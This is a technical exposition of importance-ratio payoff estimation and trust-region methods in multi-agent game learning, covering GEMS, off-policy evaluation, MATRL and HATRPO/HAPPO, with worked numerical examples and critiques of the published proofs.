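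Other gaps do cause errors. Suppose B's recorded opponents chose A and B equally often, and a new opponent would choose A 50% of the time, B 40% and C 10%. B's true average payoff is 0.5 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 + 0.1 × (−5) = 0. The weighted estimate is 0.5 because the data contain no games against C. Recording more games against A and B won't correct this error.

Even with full coverage, the estimate may be very noisy. The ratio averages 1 over the data, but the average of its square, $M$, can be much larger. If every game ends in 1 or −1 and the average result is close to 0, then $n$ weighted games give about as precise an estimate as $n/M$ new ones.

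### Sharing games between policies

*Generative Evolutionary Meta-Solver (GEMS)* (Sharma, Trivedi and colleagues, 2025) applies importance ratios to the choice of policy. GEMS keeps no payoff table and stores all its policies in one neural network, the generator. Each policy has an anchor, a short list of numbers that the generator turns into the policy's parameters. In games with many players, each player draws a policy from their meta-strategy, and GEMS uses the same games to evaluate every player's policies.

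Let $\sigma(i)$ be the probability that a player draws policy $i$, and $Y_g$ what the player earned in game $g$. After $N$ games, the estimated payoff of policy $i$ is

$$\hat v_i=\frac1N\sum_{g=1}^{N}\frac{\mathbf 1[\text{the player drew } i \text{ in game } g]}{\sigma(i)}\,Y_g.$$

This is the identity above, with a distribution of interest in which the player always chooses policy $i$ and everyone else plays as before. The other players' probabilities cancel, so the ratio is $1/\sigma(i)$ when the player drew policy $i$ and 0 otherwise.

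Suppose a player draws a policy with probability 0.02 in each of 1,000 shared games, and the policy earns 1 every time. The player draws it about 20 times, and each of those games gets a weight of 50. The estimate is the number of draws divided by 20, so 15 draws give 0.75 and 26 give 1.3, which is more than the policy can earn. The estimate's standard deviation is 0.22, even though the policy's payoff never varies. Sharma and colleagues warn that the variance can be high when a policy's probability is small.

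Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of games would remove this problem. Here that means averaging the results of the games in which the player drew the policy, which gives exactly 1. The estimate would still be noisy in practice, because real results vary and there are only 20 of them.

GEMS can also play each sampled combination several times. With two games per combination, 1,000 games cover only 500 samples, and the standard deviation in the example rises to 0.31.

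Sharing games reduces the number needed only by a factor equal to the number of players, because each game provides a result for just one policy per player. With three players and 50 equally likely policies each, 1,000 shared games give about 20 results for each of the 150 policies. Evaluating each policy in 20 separate games, against opponents drawn from the meta-strategies, would take 3,000 games. Avoiding the full table of 125,000 policy combinations gives a much larger reduction, but both methods do that.

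### A round of GEMS

1. The program estimates each policy's payoff against the other players' current meta-strategies. With more than two players it uses shared games and the formula above. In the two-player version, each policy plays new games of its own.
2. It updates the meta-strategy with an optimistic form of multiplicative weights:

$$\sigma_{t+1}(i)\;\propto\;\sigma_t(i)\,\exp\!\big(\eta\,[\,2\hat v_{t,i}-\hat v_{t-1,i}-\hat r_t\,]\big).$$

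3. It creates candidate anchors by making small random changes to good existing ones and by drawing others at random. Each candidate plays new games against the current meta-strategies, and the one with the best score joins the population.
4. It trains the generator to improve selected policies while keeping them close to their old behaviour.

In step 2, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\hat r_t$ is the average payoff over the whole mixture. Since $\hat r_t$ is the same for every policy, it cancels when the program rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. The term $2\hat v_{t,i}-\hat v_{t-1,i}$ is what the next payoff estimate would be if the latest change repeated. A low learning rate limits the effect of noise. With $\eta=0.03$, the setting for Kuhn poker, an error of 0.22 in the latest estimate changes a policy's weight by about 1.3% before rescaling.

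The score in step 3 is

$$\hat\mu(z)+\sqrt{\frac{2\hat V(z)\ln(3/\delta)}{N_z}}+\frac{3\ln(3/\delta)}{N_z-1}-\lambda_J\lVert J(z)\rVert^2,$$

where $\hat\mu$ and $\hat V$ are the mean and variance of candidate $z$'s results over $N_z$ games, and $\delta$ controls how much credit uncertain candidates get. The last term penalises anchors near which a small change alters the policy sharply. In Kuhn poker, each of the 64 candidates plays 16 games, so all of them get the same third term. At the starting setting of $\delta=0.5$, the second term is 0 for a candidate whose results never vary and about 0.24 for one that earns 0 or 1 equally often. With so few games per candidate, a lucky one can easily win the comparison.

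In step 4, the generator maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\hat A-\beta\,\text{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{new}}(z)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{old}}(z)\big)-\lambda_J\lVert J(z)\rVert^2\Big],$$

where $\hat A$ estimates how much better the policy's actions are than its average play. The KL term compares each policy with a frozen copy from before the update, which protects the other policies in the shared network, as in NeuPL-JPSRO. It is a penalty, not a fixed limit, so old policies can still drift. Games from earlier rounds then describe slightly different policies, and the draw probabilities don't correct for this. GEMS therefore plays new shared games in every round.

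### What about a newcomer that nobody has drawn?

A new policy with probability zero never appears in the shared games, and its importance ratio would be 1/0. GEMS therefore evaluates candidates in new games. The chosen candidate also needs a positive starting probability, because zero multiplied by any factor stays zero.

A tiny positive probability isn't much better. If the player picks the policy with probability 0.0005, there is a 61% chance that it never does so in 1,000 games, and the estimate is then 0. If it picks the policy once, the result of that game is multiplied by 2,000, so a win worth 1 produces an estimate of 2 when averaged over the 1,000 games.

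Wang, Cao and Tang (2026), in *Rank Without an Oracle*, prove that no other analysis of the data can fill such a gap without further assumptions. They describe two games with three players, each of whom chooses 0 or 1. In the data from both games, player 1 always chooses 0 and earns 0.4 on average, and all the other recorded results have the same distribution too. If player 1 switched to 1, the average would be 0.50 in one game and 0.55 in the other, because only the second rewards player 1 when players 1 and 2 both choose 1. Since the data look the same in either case, any test of which game produced them is wrong at least half the time in the worst case.

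They also show why a payoff model that fits the data well can be wrong about deviations. Suppose a player chose an action with probability $p$ in the data, and the model is wrong only about what happens after that action. If the player switches to always choosing it, the mistake adds $1/p$ times as much to the squared error, or 50 times as much when $p=0.02$. Their method gives no answer if the mixtures or deviations it has to check include events outside the data, or if there are too few games to estimate their payoffs precisely. In tests with three, five and eight players, it returned an answer much less often when coverage was weak.

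### Does GEMS work?

In the main result, on Kuhn poker, GEMS had an exploitability of about 0.18 after 40 rounds, averaged over five runs, compared with 0.44 for Efficient PSRO, the next best method. Both numbers are high for such a small game. Choosing every action at random has an exploitability of 0.46 with the usual stakes, or 0.92 if one adds the players' gains instead of averaging them. Double oracle with exact best responses gets to almost 0. So GEMS improved faster than Efficient PSRO under this training budget, but neither method came close to solving the game.

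It also doesn't test the ratio estimator, because Kuhn poker is a two-player game, and the two-player method plays separate games for each policy. An additional set of Kuhn experiments even refers to a routine named "meta_estimate_exact". Sharma and colleagues' follow-up tests cover learning rates, generator training and the rule for selecting candidates, but not the choice between shared and separate games.

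In a simulated game of tag with three pursuers and one evader, GEMS was about six times as fast as ordinary PSRO over 100 rounds. Its memory use stayed near 1,250 MB, while PSRO's grew to more than 2,350 MB. GEMS's pursuers learned to surround the evader, whereas PSRO's tended to chase it in a group. Much of the reduction in time and memory probably comes from storing and training one network instead of many. The population still grows, reaching 2,002 anchors after 1,000 rounds of chess, but each anchor is only eight numbers.

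Sharma and colleagues prove a bound on average exploitability that adds up the errors from the weight updates, the payoff estimates, the choice of candidates and the generator's training. But they define exploitability as the gain from switching to another policy already in the population, so the bound doesn't cover policies that GEMS hasn't found.

An appendix gives a proof that the bound extends to every policy in the full game, but the proof has an error. The candidates include all the existing policies, so the best candidate does at least as well as the best existing policy. The proof assumes that it does no better, and drops the difference between them. If the population is A and B, both players choose B, and C is a candidate, the dropped difference is 5.

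### Ratios over the actions in a game

Importance ratios can also be applied to individual actions, which allows a program to evaluate a policy that has never played. The probability of a whole game is the product of the probabilities of all the players' actions and all the chance events. Chance events have the same probability whoever plays, so they cancel and leave

$$\rho=\prod_t\prod_i\frac{\pi_i^{\text{new}}(a_t^i\mid s_t^i)}{\pi_i^{\text{old}}(a_t^i\mid s_t^i)}.$$

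Here $a_t^i$ is player $i$'s action at step $t$ and $s_t^i$ is the situation in which the player took it. Players whose policies haven't changed contribute a factor of 1. The program multiplies each game's result by $\rho$ and takes the average. If a player drew an old policy before each game, the denominator for that player is the probability that the mixture of old policies would produce those moves. The program can therefore estimate the payoff of a new policy that has never been played, provided the mixture could produce every sequence of moves the new policy might make.

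The difficulty is that these ratios multiply across moves. Suppose the average squared ratio is 1.05 at every move, which happens if the old policy chose evenly between two actions and the new one chooses them 61% and 39% of the time. Over 50 moves, the product of the ratios has an average square of $1.05^{50} \approx 11.5$. If both players change this way and make 50 moves each, the average square is $1.05^{100}$, or about 131.

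| Moves by each player | Average squared ratio, one player changed | Both changed | New games that 1,000 recorded ones are worth, one changed | Both changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 | 2.7 | 614 | 377 |
| 50 | 11.5 | 131 | 87 | 8 |
| 100 | 131 | 17,293 | 8 | less than 1 |

Most games have very small weights. If one player makes 100 moves and each action comes up 50 times, the weight is $0.95^{50}$, or about 0.08. The average weight must still be 1, so a few games have very large weights. A small dataset will usually miss those games, and the estimate will then be too close to zero. Xie, Ma and Wang (2019) show in *Towards Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning with Marginalized Importance Sampling* that this happens even if every game has a payoff of 1. The estimate is then the average weight, and its variance grows exponentially with the length of the game.

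Deterministic policies are even harder to evaluate this way, and best responses are often deterministic. If the old policy chose evenly between two actions at each of ten moves, only about one game in 1,024 matches the new policy throughout, and that game gets a weight of 1,024. Small changes are much safer. Raising an action's probability from 50% to 51.6% at every move gives an average squared ratio of only 1.1 after 100 moves. This is one reason for methods such as MATRL, which builds its meta-game from proposed updates, to limit how far a policy moves at once.

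If a program chooses how to collect the data, it can reduce the variance in advance. Liu, Chen and Zhang derive the best way to sample actions when several policies need evaluating. For a single decision, if policy $k$ chooses action $a$ with probability $\pi_k(a)$ and the action pays $f(a)$, the sampling probability should be proportional to

$$\sqrt{\sum_k \pi_k(a)^2 f(a)^2}.$$

Suppose two actions have payoffs of 1 and −1, and two policies choose the first with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. The best way to collect shared data is to choose each action half the time. With 1,000 shared games, each policy's estimate has a variance of 0.0010, compared with 0.0019 if each plays 500 games of its own. But if one policy always chooses the first action and the other always chooses the second, only separate games give exact estimates. Sharing therefore works best for similar policies, but many PSRO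 methods deliberately make their policies different.

### Reducing the variance

The simplest remedy is clipping, which caps each ratio at a chosen maximum. For example, suppose an event pays 1 and has probability 0.5 under the new policy but only 0.01 in the data, and everything else pays 0. The correct ratio for the event is 50. Capping it at 10 lowers the average estimate from 0.5 to 0.1 but divides the variance by 25. With fewer than about 150 games, the clipped estimate has a smaller average squared error than the unclipped one. With more games, its error is larger, because extra data reduce the variance but not the bias from clipping.

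A doubly robust estimate does better in this example. It starts with a model's prediction and uses the ratios only to correct the model's errors. If the model predicts a payoff of 0.9 for the event, the estimate starts at 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. Each time the event occurs, the program adds 50 × (1 − 0.9) = 5 before averaging, instead of 50 × 1 = 50.

| Method | Average estimate (true value 0.5) | Variance for one game |
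|---|---|---|
| New games with the new policy | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Ordinary importance ratio | 0.5 | 24.75 |
| Ratio capped at 10 | 0.1 | 0.99 |
| Model alone | 0.45 | 0 |
| Doubly robust | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The estimate is called "doubly robust" because it is right on average if either the ratios or the model is correct. A bad model can make the estimate noisier than ordinary importance sampling. If the model had predicted −1, each correction would have been 50 × 2 = 100.

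*Low Variance Off-policy Evaluation with State-based Importance Sampling* (Bossens and Thomas, 2022) reviews several other remedies. Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the ratios, as in the GEMS example. This keeps one huge ratio from pushing the estimate outside the range of observed results, but it introduces bias. With a single recorded game, for instance, the estimate is that game's result, however unlikely the game would be under the new policy. The bias shrinks as the data grow, but the variance can still be exponential in the length of the game.

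Per-decision importance sampling multiplies each reward only by the ratios of the moves that came before it, since later moves can't affect it. This adds no bias and helps when rewards arrive throughout the game. It makes no difference in games like chess, where the only reward comes at the end. Incremental importance sampling keeps only the last few ratios before each reward, so it ignores the effects of earlier moves.

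Bossens and Thomas's own method drops the ratios from situations where the choice of action hardly matters. Let $A$ be the product of the dropped ratios, $B$ the product of the rest and $G$ the total reward. The true value is

$$\mathbb{E}[ABG]=\mathbb{E}[A]\,\mathbb{E}[BG]+\text{Cov}(A,BG)=\mathbb{E}[BG]+\text{Cov}(A,BG),$$

because $A$ averages 1. Ignoring $A$ therefore causes a bias equal in size to the covariance. The program can estimate this covariance from the data, or use a learned model to look for situations in which all actions have nearly the same value. If it can drop 40 of the 50 moves in the earlier example, the average squared ratio falls from 11.5 to 1.6. In four single-agent test problems, the method consistently reduced variance and improved accuracy. In a game with opponents, though, a choice that doesn't matter against one opponent may matter against another, so the program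 would have to repeat the check whenever the opponents change.

Xie and colleagues compare how often the old and new policies reach each situation, which avoids multiplying ratios over the whole game. They estimate these frequencies one step at a time, using games that reached the same situation by different routes. The number of games needed grows only in proportion to the game's length if the ratios between these frequencies stay moderate and the total reward has a fixed limit, as in a game that ends in a win or a loss.

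This works only if different games pass through the same situations. In poker, a situation includes everything a player has seen and done, so each can be reached by only one route, and its frequency ratio is again a product of action ratios. Xie and colleagues note an earlier proof that no estimator can avoid exponential growth in general when the situation is the entire history.

### Estimating exploitability from recorded games

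Exploitability is harder to estimate than a single payoff, because it depends on the best response to each player's policy. Abe and Kaneko (2021), in *Off-Policy Exploitability-Evaluation in Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games*, estimate it without playing new games:

1. The program splits the recorded games into several parts. For each part, it fits a payoff model and the ratios on the other parts.
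2. It estimates what every policy in a chosen set would earn against player 2's policy, and takes the highest estimate.
3. It does the same for player 2's possible responses to player 1's policy.
4. It adds the two results. Halving the sum gives exploitability as defined here.

Abe and Kaneko tested five ways of estimating the payoffs in steps 2 and 3. Two were doubly robust. One of these multiplies action ratios, and the other uses ratios between the frequencies of situations and actions. Both were generally more accurate than ratios alone or a model alone. Abe and Kaneko also prove that the errors of both shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$ for $n$ games. The proof assumes that the ratio at each move stays below a fixed limit $C$, but the product after $T$ moves can still be as large as $C^T$.

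The ratios are smaller if the recorded games come from the same pair of policies that the program is evaluating. Only the deviating player's actions then need ratios, which reduces the average squared ratio in the 50-move example from 131 to 11.5.

Taking the highest estimate creates two further errors. If the set of possible responses doesn't include the true best response, the result is too low. But noise makes the result too high, because the highest estimate tends to be one that is too high by chance. Suppose 20 responses all earn 0 and their estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest estimate will be about 0.19 on average. Splitting the data as in step 1 doesn't prevent this, because the program takes the maximum only after combining all the parts. A program could instead use half the games to choose a response and the other half to evaluate it. The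 second estimate would be right on average for that response, though still only a lower bound on what the best response could earn.

New games, where available, provide a more reliable check. Nguyen and Wellman trained COffeE-PSRO on a fixed dataset but evaluated it in the real game. They used a simulator to train new best responses to the solutions from the last 20 of 40 rounds, added these responses to the population and re-estimated every entry in the payoff table from 1,000 new games.

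## Can a meta-game over proposed updates guarantee improvement?

Importance ratios work best when policies change only slightly, and multi-agent trust region learning (MATRL) uses them in that range. At every update, it builds a small meta-game in which each agent either keeps its current policy or adopts a slightly changed one. Wen, Chen and colleagues (2021) introduced MATRL in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Multi-Agent Trust Region Optimization* and claimed that it guarantees steady improvement for several agents learning at once. The meta-game does prevent some harmful updates, but its equilibrium can leave every agent worse off. A sounder guarantee exists for agents that share one reward and update in turn.

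### The guarantee for one agent

A trust region is a limit on how far a policy may move in one update. Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), which John Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2015, relies on a bound on how much such a move can hurt. Let $J(\pi)$ be the agent's average total reward, where a reward $t$ steps ahead counts $\gamma^t$ times as much as one now. The advantage $A_\pi(s,a)$ is how much more the agent earns by taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and then following $\pi$ than by following $\pi$ throughout. The expected advantage of a new policy $\pi'$ is

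$$g_\pi(\pi')=\sum_s d_\pi(s)\sum_a \pi'(a\mid s)\,A_\pi(s,a),$$

where $d_\pi(s)$ is how often the current policy visits $s$, with later visits discounted in the same way. With the new policy's visits in place of $d_\pi$, this formula would give the exact gain, $J(\pi')-J(\pi)$. But the agent hasn't played the new policy yet, so it has to use the current policy's visits. The bound limits the resulting error:

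$$J(\pi')-J(\pi)\;\ge\; g_\pi(\pi')-C\max_s \text{KL}\big(\pi(s)\,\|\,\pi'(s)\big),\qquad C=\frac{4\gamma\max|A_\pi|}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The right-hand side is 0 for the current policy, so an agent that picks the policy that maximizes it never does worse than before.

Practical versions are looser. TRPO replaces the penalty with a limit on the average KL divergence. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) clips the ratio between new and old action probabilities, so that moving it more than 10% or 20% from 1 does not improve the objective any further.

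### Why simultaneous updates can fail

The bound treats other agents as a fixed part of the environment. *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kuba, Chen and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the other agents update their policies too. Two agents each draw a number from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and an adjustable mean. Both earn the product of the two numbers, so their average reward is the product of the means. The trust region lets each mean change by up to 1.

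| Update | Agent 1's mean | Agent 2's mean | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.25 | 0.25 | −0.06 |
| Only agent 1 moves | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Only agent 2 moves | −0.25 | −0.75 | 0.19 |
| Both move at once | 0.75 | −0.75 | −0.56 |
| Agent 1 moves, then agent 2 responds | 0.75 | 1.25 | 0.94 |

Each agent's update is an improvement by itself, but together they make both agents worse off.

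Wen and colleagues extend the bound to simultaneous moves. Let $\pi_i$ be agent $i$'s current policy, $\hat\pi_i$ its proposed policy and $g_i$ its expected advantage when both agents may change. For two agents,

$$J_i(\hat\pi_1,\hat\pi_2)-J_i(\pi_1,\pi_2)\;\ge\; g_i(\hat\pi_1,\hat\pi_2)-\frac{4\gamma\varepsilon_i}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,(\alpha_1+\alpha_2-\alpha_1\alpha_2)^2.$$

Here $\varepsilon_i$ is the largest advantage in absolute value, and $\alpha_i$ is the most that agent $i$'s policy changes in any situation, measured by total variation. For example, going from a 50–50 choice to 55–45 is a change of 0.05. The expression in brackets is the chance that at least one agent acts differently, if each does so independently with probability $\alpha_i$. When both policies change by the same small amount, the penalty is about four times as large as for one agent.

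This bound is valid but doesn't promise an improvement, because $g_i$ can be negative. In the example it is −0.5 when both agents move.

### How MATRL works

1. The agents play with their current policies, and the program records the games.
2. Each agent computes a proposed policy with an ordinary trust-region update, as if the other agents were going to stay the same.
3. The program builds a meta-game in which each agent keeps its current policy or adopts its proposal. The payoffs are expected advantages, so both agents get 0 if both keep their current policies.
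4. It finds a Nash equilibrium of this meta-game.
5. It mixes each agent's two policies according to the equilibrium. If $w_i$ is the probability of keeping the current policy, the mixture is $\bar\pi_i=w_i\pi_i+(1-w_i)\hat\pi_i$.
6. Each agent takes a few learning steps towards a best response to the other agent's mixture. The result is its next policy.

PSRO keeps its policies and adds to them, whereas MATRL discards this two-policy population after every update. It also plays no new games to fill in the payoffs. With $x_1$ and $x_2$ standing for whichever policies the two agents choose in the meta-game, the payoff is

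$$g_i(x_1,x_2)=\sum_s d_\pi(s)\;\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\!\left[\frac{x_1(a_1\mid s)}{\pi_1(a_1\mid s)}\,\frac{x_2(a_2\mid s)}{\pi_2(a_2\mid s)}\,A_i(s,a_1,a_2)\right].$$

The program can estimate this average from the games recorded in step 1. The ratios correct for the agents' changed actions but not for changes in the situations they reach. The penalty in the bound covers the resulting error.

In the example with the two means, both agents have the same payoffs:

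| | Agent 2 keeps | Agent 2 adopts |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 keeps | 0 | 0.25 |
| Agent 1 adopts | 0.25 | −0.5 |

The meta-game has two pure equilibria, in each of which exactly one agent adopts its proposal. If agent 1 adopts, the means are 0.75 and 0.25. Both are positive, so each agent's best response in step 6 is to raise its own mean, and the collision no longer occurs. In a third, mixed equilibrium, each agent adopts with probability 1/4. Both means are then 0, so neither agent's choice affects the average reward and the best response gives no direction to move in. Wen and colleagues choose at random when there are several equilibria, so an update could stall at the mixed one.

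The equilibrium therefore determines how much each agent anticipates the other's move. If both agents keep their current policies, step 6 is ordinary independent learning. If both adopt their proposed updates, each responds to the other's predicted next policy, as in the older LookAhead method.

With $n$ agents, the meta-game has $2^n$ combinations, each with $n$ payoffs. Wen and colleagues consider this manageable for up to about five agents. Kuba and colleagues write that the method can handle only two agents, although the method's experiments included games with three and four.

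### Which way should the ratio run?

In step 6, agent 1 needs to know how well a candidate policy $\pi$ would do against agent 2's mixture $\bar\pi_2$. The recorded actions came from $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, so those policies' probabilities go in the denominators:

$$\sum_{a_1,a_2}\pi(a_1\mid s)\,\bar\pi_2(a_2\mid s)\,A_1(s,a_1,a_2)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_1,\pi_2}\!\left[\frac{\pi(a_1\mid s)}{\pi_1(a_1\mid s)}\,\frac{\bar\pi_2(a_2\mid s)}{\pi_2(a_2\mid s)}\,A_1(s,a_1,a_2)\right].$$

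Wen and colleagues print the opponent's ratio upside down, as $\pi_2/\bar\pi_2$, inside an average over actions drawn from $\bar\pi_2$. As written, the average converts results against the mixture back into results against the current policy, which would undo the meta-game. If the printed ratio is instead applied to the recorded games, which were played against the current policy, it moves the estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose agent 2 currently goes left half the time and its mixture goes left 55% of the time. If left is worth 1 to agent 1 and right is worth 0, agent 1's expected payoff against the mixture is 0.55. The correct ratio for left is 1.1, which gives 0.5 × 1.1 = 0.55. The printed ratio for left is about 0.91, which gives about 0.45.

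The detailed pseudocode has another version of the ratio, which divides one agent's action probability by the other agent's. These discrepancies are probably misprints, since the experiments went well, but anyone implementing the method needs the ratio derived above.

It can also be written as

$$\frac{\bar\pi_2}{\pi_2}=w_2+(1-w_2)\frac{\hat\pi_2}{\pi_2},$$

so it always lies between 1 and the proposal's own ratio. In the grid-world experiments, Wen and colleagues clipped it to between 0.9 and 1.1. This changes nothing unless the proposal has moved further than that, which PPO discourages but doesn't prevent. They describe the clipping as vital for stable improvement.

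### What MATRL achieved in 2021

Wen and colleagues first tested MATRL on random two-player games with two actions per player. They compared it with simple gradient learning and a version that looks one step ahead. The table gives the share of runs that converged and the average number of steps.

| Type of game | Gradient learning | With look-ahead | MATRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anticoordination | 97.5%, 89 steps | 97.5%, 83 steps | 98.3%, 76 steps |
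| Cyclic | 78.0%, 453 steps | 80.9%, 433 steps | 84.6%, 369 steps |

The differences are modest, and largest in cyclic games, where the only equilibrium is mixed.

MATRL reached a total reward of 18 in a grid world with two agents and two kinds of fruit, while independent PPO learners with the same settings stayed at −2. One agent gets 5 for an apple and −5 for a lemon, and the other gets 1 and −1, so the team does best if the second agent takes the lemons.

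In another grid world, four agents had to pass through a corridor that holds one at a time. MATRL scored 6.5, higher than the other methods, but that score is hard to judge because the paper gives the step penalty as 0.1 in one place and 1 in another. MATRL also beat independent learners and several methods with centralised training in a simulated hopping robot, in which three agents each controlled one joint.

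Wen and colleagues tested MATRL on Pong, a zero-sum video game. They saved ten versions of each agent during training and matched them against one another. MATRL's versions won most of their matches against independent learners, and later versions beat earlier ones more consistently.

Removing either the meta-game or the final best response lowered the scores, and removing the best response lowered them more. Training took about 1.1 to 1.2 times as long as with the simpler learners. These results suggest that anticipating the other agents' updates helps, but the experiments didn't test whether every update is an improvement.

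### Can the equilibrium make agents worse off?

With two agents, the meta-game always has a pure equilibrium if each agent's proposal is at least as good as its current policy when the other agent keeps its current policy. Suppose both agents adopt their proposals. If neither would gain by going back to its current policy, this is an equilibrium. If agent 1 would gain by going back, then it is an equilibrium for agent 1 to keep its current policy while agent 2 adopts its proposal. Agent 1 would lose by switching to its proposal, and agent 2 would not gain by going back, because its proposal is at least as good as its current policy against agent 1's current policy. The same argument works with the agents swapped.

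The proof doesn't extend to three agents, although Wen and colleagues say that a pure equilibrium always exists. Suppose agent 3 always gains by adopting its proposal. While agent 3 keeps its old policy, agents 1 and 2 each gain by adopting theirs. But once agent 3 has adopted, agent 1 does better by matching agent 2's choice, and agent 2 does better by making the opposite choice from agent 1. So the meta-game has no pure equilibrium, even though each proposal is an improvement by itself.

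A pure equilibrium isn't necessarily an improvement either. Take these payoffs, with agent 1's first in each cell:

| | Agent 2 keeps | Agent 2 adopts |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 keeps | 0, 0 | −2, 1 |
| Agent 1 adopts | 1, −2 | −1, −1 |

Each update raises its owner's payoff by 1 and lowers the other agent's by 2. An agent therefore does better by adopting its update whether the other agent declines (1 rather than 0) or adopts (−1 rather than −2). The only equilibrium is for both to adopt, and both lose 1. In step 6, each agent then moves further in the same direction.

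This is the prisoner's dilemma, and any method that looks for a Nash equilibrium will behave this way. Wen and colleagues report that MATRL converges well on it, but the game's only equilibrium is mutual defection, which leaves both players worse off than mutual cooperation.

In zero-sum games, the two agents can't both gain from the same update, so progress needs a different measure, such as exploitability. The earlier result that population exploitability can't rise doesn't apply to MATRL, which discards its old policies.

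The meta-game offers more protection when two agents share a reward. Suppose agent 2 adopts its proposal with probability $q$, and the shared payoff is $b$ if only agent 2 adopts. Agent 1 can get $qb$ by keeping its current policy. Since $b$ is at least 0, the expected advantage at any equilibrium is also at least 0.

This covers only the mixtures from step 5. In step 6 both agents move again at the same time, and no further meta-game checks the result. Suppose the two means in the earlier example start at −1.25 and 1.25. Both agents adopt their proposals of −0.25 and 0.25, which raises the average reward from −1.56 to −0.06. If each agent's best response then moves its mean by another 1, the means cross to 0.75 and −0.75, and the reward falls to −0.56.

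### How large is the guaranteed gain?

Wen and colleagues used a discount factor of $\gamma=0.99$ in their grid-world experiments and clipped PPO's ratios at 0.9 and 1.1. If every ratio stays in that range, each policy changes by at most 0.05. Suppose that both change by this much and the largest advantage is 1. The penalty in the bound is then

$$\frac{4\times0.99\times1}{0.01^2}\times(0.05+0.05-0.0025)^2=39{,}600\times0.0095\approx376.$$

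The expected advantage can't exceed 100, because the discounted visits add up to $1/(1-\gamma)=100$ and no advantage is above 1. The bound therefore allows for a loss of at least 276, however good the update looks.

The limit on the expected advantage is actually even lower, because a lemma in the same paper shows that policies this similar can gain at most 2 × 0.0975 = 0.195 on average in any situation, or 19.5 in total. Before simplifying the penalty, the proof derives a sharper form of it, but that form is about 35, which still exceeds 19.5. The simplified bound can guarantee a gain only if each policy changes by less than about 0.0025.

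The single-agent bound is loose too. If only one agent moves by 0.05, the penalty is 99, while the expected advantage is at most 10. This guarantee therefore can't explain the good results in the experiments, although a loose bound doesn't mean that the updates are harmful.

Mixing the policies reduces the penalty because a mixture is closer to the current policy than the full proposal is. Wen and colleagues consider this a tighter bound. But mixing also changes the expected advantage, and the penalty stays the same if both agents adopt their proposals completely, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

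### What the other theorems establish

Wen and colleagues prove that the mixtures from step 5 form a "weak stable fixed point" of the game restricted to policies between the current and proposed ones. This means that neither agent can increase its expected advantage by changing only its own mixture within that range. The result follows directly from the definition of a Nash equilibrium.

The words "weak stable" add only that the point isn't a strict minimum. No point in this restricted game can be a strict minimum, because an agent's expected advantage is linear in that agent's own mixture and so can't rise in both directions.

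In fully cooperative games, these fixed points are not stable when both agents mix, contrary to the claim in the appendix. In the example with two means, the mixed equilibrium has both means at 0. The reward increases if both means rise and decreases if one rises and the other falls, so this is a saddle point. Step 6 should help the agents leave saddle points, but at this one the best response gives no direction.

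The convergence theorem is local. MATRL ends up within a small error of a stable fixed point if the agents' payoffs are smooth, the steps are small enough and learning starts close enough to that point. The proof relies on the theorem on fixed points for this stability, but that theorem shows only that the point isn't a strict minimum, so stability has to be assumed and MATRL doesn't ensure it. The convergence theorem also doesn't show that learning gets near a stable point, or that such a point is good for the agents, since both players defecting in the prisoner's dilemma can be stable.

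Still, local convergence is useful in games where ordinary learning cycles instead of converging. Wen and colleagues tested a game in which two players adjust numbers $x$ and $y$ to reduce the losses $\tfrac12x^2+10xy$ and $\tfrac12y^2-10xy$. With a step size of 0.02, simultaneous gradient steps make the players spiral slowly outwards, increasing their distance from the equilibrium at (0, 0) by about 0.02% per step. Looking one step ahead reduces the distance by about 4% per step. In the experiment, MATRL converged fastest.

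### Updating agents in turn

Kuba and colleagues update agents one after another in random order, rather than simultaneously. Their two methods, Heterogeneous-Agent Trust Region Policy Optimisation (HATRPO) and Heterogeneous-Agent Proximal Policy Optimisation (HAPPO), are for agents that share a reward.

The theory starts from a way to split up the advantage of a joint action. It equals the advantage of agent 1's action while the others play as usual, plus the further advantage of agent 2's action given agent 1's, and so on. The intermediate terms cancel, so the sum is exact. Applying TRPO's bound to the whole team then gives

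$$J(\pi')-J(\pi)\;\ge\;\sum_{m=1}^{n}\Big[g^m(\pi'_{1},\dots,\pi'_m)-C\max_s\text{KL}\big(\pi_m(s)\,\|\,\pi'_m(s)\big)\Big],$$

where $g^m$ is the expected advantage that agent $m$'s change adds after the earlier agents have changed. Each agent in turn chooses the policy that maximises its own bracket. It can always get 0 by staying the same, so no bracket is negative, and the shared reward never falls. Unlike MATRL, this procedure subtracts the penalty when it chooses an update.

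All $n$ updates can use the same recorded games. Before agent $m$ learns, the program multiplies each estimated advantage by the earlier agents' ratios:

$$M_m(s,a)=\prod_{j<m}\frac{\pi'_j(a_j\mid s)}{\pi_j(a_j\mid s)}\;\hat A(s,a).$$

If agent 1 has raised an action's probability from 0.4 to 0.7, games with that action now count 1.75 times as much for agent 2. If agent 1 has only one other action, games with the other action now count half as much. Agent 2 can therefore respond to agent 1's new policy before anyone has played it.

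Kuba and colleagues also prove that if every order of updates has a positive probability of being used, any policy combination the procedure converges to is a Nash equilibrium. That equilibrium may be a poor one, such as both agents going to the park in the meeting game.

The practical methods lose the exact guarantee. They use estimated advantages, and HATRPO limits the average KL divergence instead of subtracting a penalty based on the largest KL divergence. Its lowest limit in the robot experiments was 0.0001, with a discount factor of 0.99. If an agent's policy changes by this much in every situation and the largest advantage is 1, the penalty is about 4, which is more than the expected advantage of at most 1.4. HAPPO replaces the limit with PPO's clipping.

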